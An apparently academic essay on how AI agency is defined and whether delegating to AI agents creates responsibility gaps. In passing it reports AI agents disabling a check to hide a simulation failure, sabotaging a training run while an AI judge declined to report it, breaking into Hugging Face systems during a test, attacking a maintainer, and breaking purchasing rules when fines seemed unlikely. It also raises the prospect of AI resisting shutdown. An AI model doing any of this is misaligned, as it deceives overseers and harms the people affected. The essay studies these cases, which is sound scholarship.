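Soltanzadeh defines agents by their impact on the people who attribute agency to them. An asteroid that hits a planet outside the Milky Way has an effect but isn't an agent, because it plays no part in anyone's activities. Dice are agents when someone rolls them to decide what to wear. An ultrasound scanner is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for one who ignores them, even if the images are identical.

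Agents have impact through six channels, which the bank illustrates well:

- goal setting: the board decides to lend more to small firms
- sensation: application forms and credit records supply information
- evaluation: the model turns the information into a score
- action: someone releases the money or sends a refusal
- design: engineers decide what the model can take into account
- regulation: laws and the bank's own policies limit what everyone else does

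People have traditionally regarded goal setting as the most powerful channel, so they attribute more agency to a commander who orders a strike than to the soldier who fires. Soltanzadeh argues that AI can reverse this order. If loan officers follow every score a model gives, the model has more agency over lending than the officers who formally decide. A regulator using the definitions based on capacities would miss this almost entirely, because the model can neither act nor plan.

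Some theorists attribute agency only to combinations of people and machines. Soltanzadeh rejects this because there is always a larger combination. A radar and its operator belong to a unit, the unit to an army and the army to an alliance, but the law needs to identify individuals at some level. On the impact account, the radar, the operator and the unit can each be an agent at its own level.

The account counts dice as agents, which many people will see as a reason to reject it. More importantly for a regulator, it makes whether a system is an agent depend on how people use it, so nobody can be sure of the answer before the system goes into service.

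### The case against calling AI an agent

Sceptics think most of these writers stretch the word "agency" until it means something else. Wong, the most cautious sceptic, mainly objects that AI researchers take their systems' agency for granted while being far more careful about claiming that the systems understand anything. Philosophers usually ask which of a person's movements are actions, such as raising an arm, and which are not, such as an arm jerking upwards. That question assumes the person can act, which still has to be established for an AI system.

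Wong describes two ways to tell whether a system is an agent, and thinks neither is enough alone. One is to study its behaviour, but people attribute agency too readily, even to moving geometric shapes, as the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed in 1944. The other is to study its internal organisation, but researchers tend to look for whatever humans or animals have and so rule out unfamiliar designs in advance. A regulator who followed this advice wouldn't take an impressive demonstration as proof of agency, or conclude that a system lacks agency because "it only predicts the next word".

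Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, attacks the 2004 definition with a counterexample. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle can sense food, work out where to bend and bring the food to the mouth without instructions from the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being severed. It is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, as the definition requires. Yet the tentacle isn't an agent, because nothing inside it distinguishes fetching food from twitching once it is severed, and its movement counts as fetching only in relation to the whole octopus.

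Figà-Talamanca argues that AI systems are in the same position because they pursue goals they can't generate. They are better described as scaffolds, meaning structures in the environment that people use to think and act. These scaffolds are unusually responsive, and they are contested because it can be hard to say who owns an action that someone carries out through them.

One objection is that a sailor's work also makes sense only as part of running the ship. Figà-Talamanca answers that an observer can describe the sailor's actions as intentional even in isolation, but can't describe a compass that way. This answer works for a compass and perhaps for a route planner, but it's less convincing for the payment agent. If the agent notices two invoices for the same delivery and emails the supplier to ask why, an observer who knew nothing about the company could still say what it was trying to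 do. The point about borrowed goals still holds, but many employees also work toward goals that someone else chose.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a stricter test drawn from theories of embodied minds. An autonomous agent must produce and sustain itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its environment. Language models fail the first two requirements and partly fail the third. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a model "a library-that-talks". But they argue that dismissing these systems as mere statistics hides how deeply they change what people do, including how people form intentions when they write with a model's help.

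Timaite and Castelle (2025) raise a more political objection in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property of a system, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They therefore consider talk of systems with "increasing agency" to be nonsense. They cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also warn that companies have an incentive to promote agent talk, because it could shift blame from the developer to an opaque neural network.

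Chan and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about blame. They agreed that companies should remain responsible, but thought that denying AI agency would make the problem worse. They argued that people who believe machines can't have agency won't notice when they are giving up their own.

### Three systems, eleven answers

None of these writers discusses all three systems, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from their criteria.

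| Definition | Thermostat | Credit-scoring model | AI agent with payment authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gahnberg | An artificial agent, but too predictable to have artificial agency | Has artificial agency if it is both opaque and unpredictable | Has artificial agency |
| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent | Not an agent alone; perhaps one together with its retraining | Agent, if its notes change how it behaves |
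| Floridi's later view | Borderline | Probably an agent | Agent |
| Dung | Borderline on goals, weak on the rest | Probably not an agent; no efficacy | Agent; strong on efficacy, doubtful on acting for reasons |
| Chan and colleagues | Very little agency; people specify its method completely | Little agency; an officer stands between score and loan | Considerable agency |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Very low profile | Low profile; one narrow task | Fairly high profile, depending on its permissions |
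| Chai and Railton | Barely an agent, like a motion-sensitive light | Not usually regarded as an agent | Agent whose main goals come from people |
| Soltanzadeh | Weak agent, through action | Strong agent, through evaluation, if officers follow it | Strong agent, through evaluation and action |
| Figà-Talamanca | Not an agent | Scaffold for the bank's decisions | Scaffold, with disputed ownership of its actions |
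| Barandiaran and Almendros | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent; the company sets its goals |
| Timaite and Castelle | Agent only if people treat it as one | Agent only if people treat it as one | The likeliest of the three for people to treat as one |

The definitions disagree most about the credit model. It can keep thousands of people from getting a mortgage, yet several definitions classify it with the thermostat. They aren't wrong to do so, because agency and importance are different things, but a regulator who used agency in this sense to decide what to regulate would miss one of the most familiar kinds of automated decision.

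### Thresholds, grades and arrangements

A threshold definition such as the one from 2004 determines which systems a rule covers. Companies like thresholds because they can tell whether their systems are covered, but they can also design systems to fall outside the definition. A company could delete the payment agent's notes each night so that it no longer adapts and no longer meets the definition. The agent could still pay a fraudster, and might do so more often without its notes.

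An agent's grade determines how strictly a rule applies to it. A payment agent with a £50 limit could need only a monthly check, while one with a £50,000 limit could need a manager's approval for unusual payments. But people have to agree on the grades, which is harder for office software than for cars. The payment agent becomes more powerful whenever an employee gives it another password, so a certificate for the product wouldn't be enough. Each deployment would need its own grade, which would have to change with the agent's permissions.

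A relational definition leads a regulator to examine the whole arrangement. An investigator who took Soltanzadeh's view of the bank would ask how often officers overrule the score, how long they have for each file and whether anyone penalises them for disagreeing. The answers could show that the officer's approval is a formality, which a test of the model alone would never reveal. But the whole arrangement is a poor basis for a licensing rule because it has no clear boundary.

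A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring registration above a simple threshold, matching the testing to what each deployment can do, and investigating the whole arrangement after something goes wrong. It would need a separate rule for systems like the credit model, based on how their decisions affect people.

### Whether accountability needs a settled definition

For most purposes, a regulator does not need to decide which definition of agency is correct. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed systems, notes that no definition of an AI agent is widely accepted. It does not settle on one, and loosely adopts the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. Even with these rough criteria, it found that only 19.4% of the indexed systems disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Those gaps matter whether or not the systems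 are agents in a philosophical sense.

The same holds for a person with a grievance. An applicant rejected by a bank needs the bank to give reasons and a court or ombudsman that can question those reasons. The bank is the actor in Bovens's terms, and nobody has to classify its software first. Several writers who define artificial agency would accept this, because they separate agency from responsibility. Chan and colleagues, for example, compare the company behind an AI system to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring.

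Unlike the others, Timaite and Castelle hold that agency can't be separated from social accountability, so people who call software an agent have begun to treat it as something that can take the blame. If they are right, careful definitions in academic papers won't prevent this, because customers and juries will understand "agent" in its ordinary sense. Experiments could test whether people react this way.

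The definition matters more if someone proposes that the software itself should answer to a forum, as some advocates of legal personhood for AI do. Being interactive or having an impact wouldn't be enough, because dice would also qualify. An actor that owes an explanation presumably needs reasons of its own, which is close to the most demanding of Dung's dimensions. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a similar view from the philosopher Jeff Sebo, who spoke at a symposium where philosophers and AI researchers failed to agree on what agency requires. Sebo distinguished minimal agency, which needs only goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds the ability to revise them in the light of reasons. Questions of responsibility are more closely connected with beliefs and reasons than with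 minimal agency. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

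## The case that delegating to machines is a new problem

The strongest case that delegating decisions to machines creates a new problem has three premises:

1. Delegation to people works partly because the delegates also have to answer for what they do.
2. An artificial agent has no career, reputation or liberty to lose.
3. The people around the agent may lack the foresight and control that would make it fair to blame them.

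If all three premises are true, an organisation can delegate a decision to something that will never answer for it, and when the decision goes badly, there may be nobody else who can fairly be held responsible. The premises come from different debates. Recent work on AI agents mostly concerns what a machine stands to lose, while the worry about whether the people around it can fairly be held responsible goes back to philosophical arguments about learning machines and robot weapons.

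### Delegates who expect to answer

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to rescue a failed series of physics simulations. The agent can read the error logs, change the settings and run the job again. Suppose the simulation failed because of a physical instability, and the first sign was a slow drift in a quantity that should stay constant. The agent could add artificial damping, accept less precise answers, or switch off the check that detected the drift. Any of these might let the job finish but would also hide evidence the scientists need.

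A human scientist could take the same shortcuts, but has a reason not to because the laboratory can limit what he or she may do in future. The caseworker who expects a question about the doctor's letter is under similar pressure. DeBardeleben claims only that this pressure exists before the scientist decides, not that it is always fair or strong. It is also part of why people trust pilots they have never met, because they trust the system that trains pilots and investigates accidents.

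The evidence on how well penalties discipline people is mixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* describes a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, and more parents then came late because they treated the fine as a price. It also cites Tom Tyler, who argues that people obey laws mainly because they regard the authority behind them as legitimate. If Tyler is right, fear of consequences matters less than premise 1 suggests. But a daycare fine isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, since nobody asked the parents to explain themselves. A scientist who has to justify a missing check to colleagues can't just pay a fee and carry on. Premise 1 is plausible as long as it treats having to answer for decisions as one of several things that keep delegation stable.

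### An agent with nothing to lose

Engineers can retrain an AI agent, take away its tools or shut it down. DeBardeleben considers these controls useful, but none of them gives the agent a stake in the outcome. An agent may predict that a looser setting will hide a flaw in the model and still choose it, because it doesn't have to bear the consequences.

*No One to Blame* describes an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent system, that submitted code to the programming library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. It later posted an apology and immediately went on submitting code to other projects. A human contributor who did that would have a reputation to repair. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that people and agents often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but the agents don't reliably behave as if accountable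 to that owner.

Agents react to information about penalties, but that information can make them less likely to comply. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve, with Gemini 3 Flash dropping from 100% to 34%.

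The company would have paid that fine, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would react to a penalty of its own. It does show that a model can treat someone else's penalty as one more cost to weigh, predicting it without having a stake in it. The daycare parents made a similar calculation, so machines aren't alone in weighing penalties, but the model's calculation is unusual because the agent's own future isn't part of it. Premise 2 therefore looks right for today's systems.

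### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry: the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for the system, and not on the component that chose the action. People often propose remedies for it that in fact solve different problems. DeBardeleben separates four, and the simulation shows how they differ:

- Alignment acts on the model's behaviour. Developers might train the agent not to conceal numerical failures. This makes the shortcut less likely, but gives the agent no stake in the result.
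- Accountability acts on a person. A scientist who hides a failure may lose authority later, and knows it beforehand.
- Liability acts on the organisation that deploys the agent or the company that sold it. It gives them a reason to prevent and repair harm, but affects the agent only through the way they set it up.
- Structural trust comes from the operating arrangements. The laboratory can limit what the agent may change, have someone else review its proposals and make sure it can undo mistakes.

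A well-aligned agent may therefore still be unaccountable, and a laboratory's liability does not mean that anything deterred the agent. DeBardeleben partly accepts the reply that organisations are already liable, but points out that liability does little before harm occurs unless the organisation turns it into controls. For the simulation, one component could propose a change, another could check it against the diagnostic evidence, and a third could run it in a restricted workspace.

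A second AI model isn't automatically an independent check. DeBardeleben cites a simulated experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI judge that reviewed the records shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

Delegating to machines can be a new problem even if someone is still responsible for the outcome. DeBardeleben says people were responsible when agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an OpenAI test in July 2026, because people had chosen the task, the safeguards and the containment.

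### Machines that nobody can predict

Premise 3 is much older. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the view that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do. Ordinary machines fit this view. Operators know from the manual what the machine will do, so they are responsible if they use it as described and something goes wrong. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

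Machines that keep learning after they are deployed upset this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the terrain, records how hard it was to cross and uses those records to choose its route. The rover drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sensible and correctly written, and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. In another of his examples, a robot pet learns that galloping uses less power, and runs into a child. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like these, where nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

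Better engineering wouldn't remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Supervision wouldn't remove it either, because some machines act too fast for a person to follow and others exist because no expert is available. Matthias remarks that nobody would need the machines if an expert could watch over every one of them.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who wrote the prompt can predict what an agent will do, since it may hallucinate or follow instructions planted by a third party. These agents can surprise people without learning during use, so the argument is no longer limited to the learning machines Matthias had in mind. Speed also reduces control. In *Delegation Without Living Governance*, Rohde (2026) gives the example of a chief executive whose authority becomes mostly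 nominal because an AI system carries out the strategy through thousands of small decisions that no one reviews.

One of Matthias's own examples counts against him, because the people involved can foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist rarely misses a cancer, because its designers accepted more false alarms. Nobody can predict which healthy patients will get a frightening result, but everyone involved knows that some will. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't to blame and that society has chosen to accept the risk. That may be right, but then somebody made the choice and can be asked to defend it. Thompson's executive was similarly responsible for a kind of mistake without having foreseen the particular one. Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability mostly as one thing,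 although someone can have one without the other.

### A war crime without a criminal

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks what would happen if an autonomous aircraft bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons and were trying to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It knows that they are surrendering and has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers three possible defendants:

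- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a system that makes its own choices can go beyond anything they intended. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft. But if it really chose its own targets, the officer is being punished for a decision that he or she didn't control.
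- The machine made the decision, but Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would leave people owing it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Stopping it from playing online chess wouldn't count.

Child soldiers pose a problem similar to that of autonomous weapons. They are too independent for their commanders to fully control, but too immature to bear the blame. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because bereaved families are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

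Writers often cite Matthias and Sparrow together, but the two disagree about when a responsibility gap arises. For Matthias, it is enough that nobody could predict or control the machine. Sparrow allows that the officer can remain responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as when an artillery shell lands off target. The problem becomes acute only when the weapon chooses its targets in some stronger sense, which Sparrow didn't think existing weapons did. The agent that loosens a setting to finish a simulation seems closer to the stray shell, because it is still pursuing the goal the laboratory gave it. Sparrow's argument therefore supports the idea of a responsibility gap in offices and laboratories less than it may seem to.

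Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would give victims' relatives someone to question, and it would be fairer to an officer who had agreed to it than to one who had not. But although that officer would be answerable for a massacre he or she neither ordered nor expected, it's doubtful that the promise could make him or her guilty of it.

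### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that debates about "the" responsibility gap run several problems together.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software produced a diagnosis |
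| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | A private contractor can't or won't say why its software made mistakes with welfare claims |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | A manager sincerely believes that a product's effects on users' privacy are someone else's concern |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with gaps in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that even this kind of gap isn't entirely new, because the problem of many hands already caused it in bureaucracies and companies. AI adds software that is hard to explain, and often more participants. A single self-driving car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers and several public agencies. These gaps also cause practical harm, because people who can always excuse themselves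 have less reason to be careful, and angry victims may blame a scapegoat.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give the best reply to premise 3. A commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for that decision, and a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. Unpredictability excuses people only if they had no good reason to expect it, and most organisations that deploy AI agents now have good reason to expect it.

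The reply doesn't cover cases where a company tests a system properly and restricts it sensibly, but the system still causes a kind of harm that no one expected. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, regard some such cases as acceptable, as when a bridge collapses despite all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people still disagree about which precautions are reasonable for AI. Until they agree, it will often be unclear whether an accident was nobody's fault or somebody should have done more to prevent it.

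Talk of autonomy can also make human control look weaker than it was. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) attributes this to the word's two meanings. Engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without step-by-step prompts, while philosophers in Kant's tradition call a being autonomous if it gives itself moral law. A company that blames a deleted database on the agent's autonomy leaves out the people who set the agent's permissions and approved its use. Medsker and Virmani still think accountability is failing, because many people contribute to each outcome, agents act too fast for anyone to intervene, and laws don't fit the ways agents fail.

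### A gap or a displacement

An accountability gap exists when no one can fairly answer for a harm. Accountability is displaced when someone does answer for the harm, but a different person or system made the decision. DeBardeleben describes accountability as "displaced outward", away from the process that selected the action.

Suppose the laboratory's agent switches off the check and the scientists publish a false result. This is a case of displacement, because the director can explain why the agent had that power, withdraw the paper and perhaps lose a grant. It would be a gap only if the laboratory had taken reasonable care and nobody could have expected an agent to tamper with a check, which is hard to claim now that DeBardeleben has published the example.

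Premises 1 and 2 establish only displacement. If having to answer for their decisions helps keep human delegates in line, and a machine can't answer for its decisions, then delegation to machines lacks one of the usual checks. Someone else may still be able to answer, though. A gap also requires premise 3, which is only that people *may* lack foresight and control. The argument therefore shows that gaps are possible in some cases, not that every delegation to a machine creates one.

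Even where a gap exists, it is a gap in blame, because a forum can still demand an explanation from people who could not have foreseen the harm, as parliament can from a blameless minister. Of the four gaps in the table, only the culpability gap clearly fits the strict definition. The welfare contractor could answer if the law required it to. The doctor still owes the patient an explanation but can give only a poor one, and active responsibility concerns what people do before any harm occurs.

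*No One to Blame* accepts that some of the missing accountability will never come back. It argues that AI systems lack capacities that accountability presupposes, such as being able to experience punishment or remorse, so governance can only "relocate or contain" the problem. Lawmakers could relocate it by making people liable regardless of fault, which is displacement on purpose. A computer scientist interviewed for the study compared AI to a dog: if it bites someone, the victim sues the owner. (Confusingly, the paper uses "accountability displacement" for something else, the ways in which companies and others shift accountability away from themselves.)

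Holding an owner responsible, as we do with dogs, requires being able to find the owner. The person behind the OpenClaw agent could not be identified for over a week. Someone may well have been able to answer for the attack, but nobody knew who. Better record-keeping could fix this problem, which is neither a gap nor a displacement. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) regards agents without an identifiable human owner as the most difficult challenge. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further, offering a proof that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions.

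Displacement alone is a problem, but a more manageable one than a gap. The director's fear of losing a grant can only influence how the director sets up the agent, not the agent itself at the moment it chooses. A director who takes that setup seriously might still get more reliable results than one who trusts a careless employee.

### Sanctions that a machine might care about

Premise 2 could stop being true if future AI systems develop a lasting interest in staying in operation or keeping a good reputation, because penalties might then deter them. DeBardeleben accepts this possibility in principle but notes that most current systems have no such interest. Any memory an agent has is usually stored in the software around the model.

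Some sanctions for AI already have close equivalents in engineering. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes penalties that lower a learning agent's reward, and restrictions that stop an agent from dealing with others and can become harsher after repeated violations. DeBardeleben would call these feedback, not accountability. The distinction matters less if these sanctions work, because an institution that wants honest simulations may not care whether an agent fears a penalty or has learned to avoid what leads to one.

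Sanctions may not work on AI agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that, in a simulated town of AI agents, sanctions didn't change the behaviour of the agents that received them. But the study used only one family of models, and a single agent committed most of the crimes.

DeBardeleben's main reply is that success could be worse, because a system with a strong stake in its own survival might resist being shut down, or hide its defects to keep its authority. People hide mistakes for the same reason, but institutions have long experience of catching human employees. They would have to learn how to catch a system that may work faster than its supervisors. DeBardeleben concludes that sanctions would help only if people could impose them reliably and without giving the system new reasons to evade control. This is a strong argument against deliberately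 building in a desire to survive. It is a weaker argument against modest penalties, such as losing access to one tool, but those wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't mind the loss.

On Sparrow's account of punishment, a machine that could suffer for its crimes would also have moral claims on the people who used it, so an army that built such machines to spare its soldiers would have to grieve for the machines as well.

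## The case that people and organisations remain accountable

Many scholars disagree with arguments about accountability gaps. They think that because people design, buy and switch on artificial agents, people should answer for what the agents do, much as a railway company answers for its trains. These scholars agree that accountability often fails, but they blame people and institutions for letting someone off. On this continuity view, AI is the latest of many things that organisations have used to avoid accountability.

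### Four barriers from 1996

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were losing accountability as they handed important tasks to computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faults injured and killed patients. Software then mostly followed rules that programmers had written. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revisited her argument for machine learning.

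Nissenbaum took her theory of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through their own fault. Accountable people step forward and answer for such harms. Nissenbaum expected fewer people to do so as computers spread, partly from puzzlement and partly to avoid blame. She described four barriers to accountability.

The first is many hands, the problem Thompson had found among officials. In computing, it arises within companies, between teams of engineers, between programs that rely on one another, and between software and hardware. The programmer who made a mistake is also rarely the person whose use of the program causes harm. Machine learning involves still more people, because developers often start from a model that another company trained. But Cooper and colleagues call tracing the resulting harms "an addressable technical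 challenge".

Bugs are the second barrier. People treat them as a natural hazard, or, in Nissenbaum's words, as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Better debugging tools can make it negligent to leave a bug that was once excusable, but machine learning has created new errors that look unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected some mistakes. If it performs much worse, they can call the drop a bug instead of admitting negligence.

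The third barrier is people's tendency to blame the computer when it takes over a responsible person's job. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, because the bullet helped to cause the death but didn't intend anything.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep their rights as owners but disclaim responsibility for their products, often in terms that customers accept by opening a package or clicking a button.

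These barriers come from how people make, sell and talk about software, and Cooper and colleagues say they may not be essential to it. Nissenbaum's essay describes accountability disappearing, but it still supports the continuity view because better practices could reverse the loss if bad ones caused it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2004), Nissenbaum recommended assuming that someone is to blame for a malfunction unless careful consideration shows that nobody is.

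Matthias instead asked who had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, and concluded that sometimes nobody did. Nissenbaum's presumption is a good rule for investigators, who might otherwise give up too soon, but it can't guarantee that anyone deserves blame.

### Artefacts and their makers

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computer ethics, thought that much of the trouble over responsibility for software came from vague expectations. In 1995 work with John Mulvey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, she noted that software makers complained they couldn't control how customers used their products. Customers, meanwhile, expected the makers to take responsibility for disasters, as other manufacturers did. Johnson and Mulvey proposed treating designers as fiduciaries, experts whom clients rely on to help them make better decisions. Designers and clients would share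 decisions, and each would know what to expect of the other.

Johnson later made a more practical argument, that holding people responsible will "keep the pressure on developers" to make autonomous devices safe. This argument doesn't depend on what any developer foresaw. It treats responsibility partly as something a society assigns because of the good it does.

Joanna Bryson, the computer scientist who gave the keynote on the limits of artificial agency, has long argued that AI systems are artefacts and that responsibility for them belongs with the people who make and operate them. Her position helps answer Sparrow's comparison between programmers and parents whose children have left home. Unlike those parents, an AI company can retrain its system or take it off the market, and it usually earns money from it for as long as customers use it.

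A third writer, John Ladd, argued in 1989 that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be shared out. A hospital that buys an unsuitable diagnostic program, the company that oversold it and the doctor who ignored an obvious error could all be fully to blame for the same missed cancer. People often assume that each extra culprit reduces the guilt of the rest, which makes it easy to clear each person by pointing to the others and then claim that there is a responsibility gap.

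### Whether responsibility gaps exist or matter

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks people who believe in responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why anyone should worry about them. He counts a case as a gap only if the system's autonomy is the reason nobody can fairly be blamed.

Königs imagines an engineer who builds and releases a highly autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't control or predict in any detail. She makes no effort to reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures some bystanders. Hardly anyone would excuse her on the grounds that the vehicle acted by itself, and people would be even less forgiving if she had known of a high risk or wanted to hurt someone. Königs concludes that responsibility gaps can arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant any harm. He doesn't rule out such cases, but he thinks that people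 who believe in these gaps have yet to identify them.

Königs's second argument relies mainly on this restriction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci feared that people who could escape blame would be less careful. But if careless people still face blame, punishment and damages, they still have a reason to take care. Königs adds that it might be fair to make people pay compensation for a harm even if they don't deserve blame for it.

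He also rejects Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. The most widely accepted rules for conduct in war require soldiers to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm proportionate, and use the least harmful means available. An autonomous weapon could comply with all three even if nobody were responsible for its actions. If it deliberately killed civilians, the attack would violate the rules whether or not someone was responsible.

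Sparrow's deeper reason was respect for the enemy. Königs replies that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that an army has other ways to express it, such as building monuments to the people its weapons kill. This reply seems hasty, because a monument doesn't tell bereaved families who killed their relatives or why.

The argument about incentives is better, but it covers less than it appears to. Königs says explicitly that he is discussing the penalties people could justly face, not the ones they actually face. He also has his engineer design, build and operate the vehicle alone, to set aside the problem of many hands. In a real company, hundreds of people might share that work. Some may have been careless, and so blameworthy, but they will have little reason to change if they expect that nobody can prove it. Königs shows that it would be fair to blame careless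 people, but he leaves open whether any forum could identify them.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further by denying that technology creates a gap at all. He describes moral responsibility as a "dynamic and flexible process" that can take in new technological entities. His argument gives Bryson only limited support, because a practice flexible enough to include machines might not leave all the responsibility with people. Tigard pursued that possibility in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), where he examines how people can and cannot hold machines responsible.

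### Talos, the Golem and an old habit

Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (*Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*), argues that AI's failures have familiar causes, as people have always delegated authority to artefacts. The paper treats AI's ethical failures as governance failures, in which people hand over authority without keeping responsibility. In Radanliev's view, AI increases the scale and speed of this problem but doesn't change its structure.

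Much of his material comes from myths and early machines. He asks what authority each artificial agent had, how people could stop it and how it failed. Talos, a bronze giant in Greek myth, circled Crete three times a day and threw rocks at approaching ships. He couldn't tell traders from pirates, and he died when the sorceress Medea removed the nail that sealed his only vein. The Golem of Prague was a clay figure that protected the Jewish ghetto. Rabbi Loew deactivated it every Friday evening by removing the *shem*, the sacred name that animated it.

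The myths illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it. Storytellers decided why Talos failed, so his fate can't show why software fails. Radanliev describes his main claim as philosophical. He holds that moral agency requires intention, consciousness and an understanding of norms, and that AI systems lack these, so responsibility stays with people.

More usefully, he separates who is responsible from whether anyone can enforce that responsibility. Designers, deployers, operators, institutional leaders and public authorities remain responsible even when a system surprises them. Enforcement can still fail because countries compete, companies race one another, anyone can download openly released models, and firms can move to places with weaker rules. Someone who holds the continuity view can therefore admit that nobody was held to account for a harm and still maintain that someone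 was responsible, as with the unidentified owner of the OpenClaw agent.

Radanliev also responds to the worry about speed. Nobody can supervise a self-driving car's choice in the instant before a crash, but people exercised judgement beforehand, when they set its safety thresholds and tested it, and investigators can exercise judgement afterwards. This is convincing if the developers considered the trade-off, but less so for the agent that rescued a failed simulation by switching off a check, because its developers may never have thought about that check.

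His account of opacity is also only partly right. He argues that people can't understand these systems because organisations divide the work among many parties without clear lines of accountability. That surely makes the systems harder to understand, but an engineer who trained a neural network alone and kept perfect records might still be unable to explain one of its outputs.

Radanliev lists five conditions for delegating properly:

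- outsiders can trace and review how developers built and deployed the system
- people can interrupt it
- developers release risky capabilities in stages and can withdraw them where feasible
- explicit limits apply to its scale, its autonomy and its role in critical infrastructure
- developers report their largest training runs

A benefits office could adopt the first two immediately. They would help a tribunal establish who approved the system and who could have stopped it, but the tribunal might still not know why the system refused a particular claim.

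### Who gains from talk of machine agency

Some defenders of the continuity view also argue that calling software an agent helps companies avoid blame. Timaite and Castelle said this about AI in 2025, but computer scientists had objected to similar language for decades. The software ethicist Donald Gotterbarn objected to the phrase "computer error" because it discourages programmers from seeing the error as their own. Ladd thought it was an illusion that people had "delegated" their decisions to computers and so made the computers responsible.

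An early study suggests that people fall for the illusion easily. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male undergraduates studying computer science. Most of them (83%) thought that computers made decisions, had intentions or both, and 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small and narrow, but these students knew more about computers than most people, and the software of the time was far less humanlike than a modern chatbot. Most of the students who saw some agency in computers didn't consistently blame them, so describing computers as agents doesn't automatically shift blame to them.

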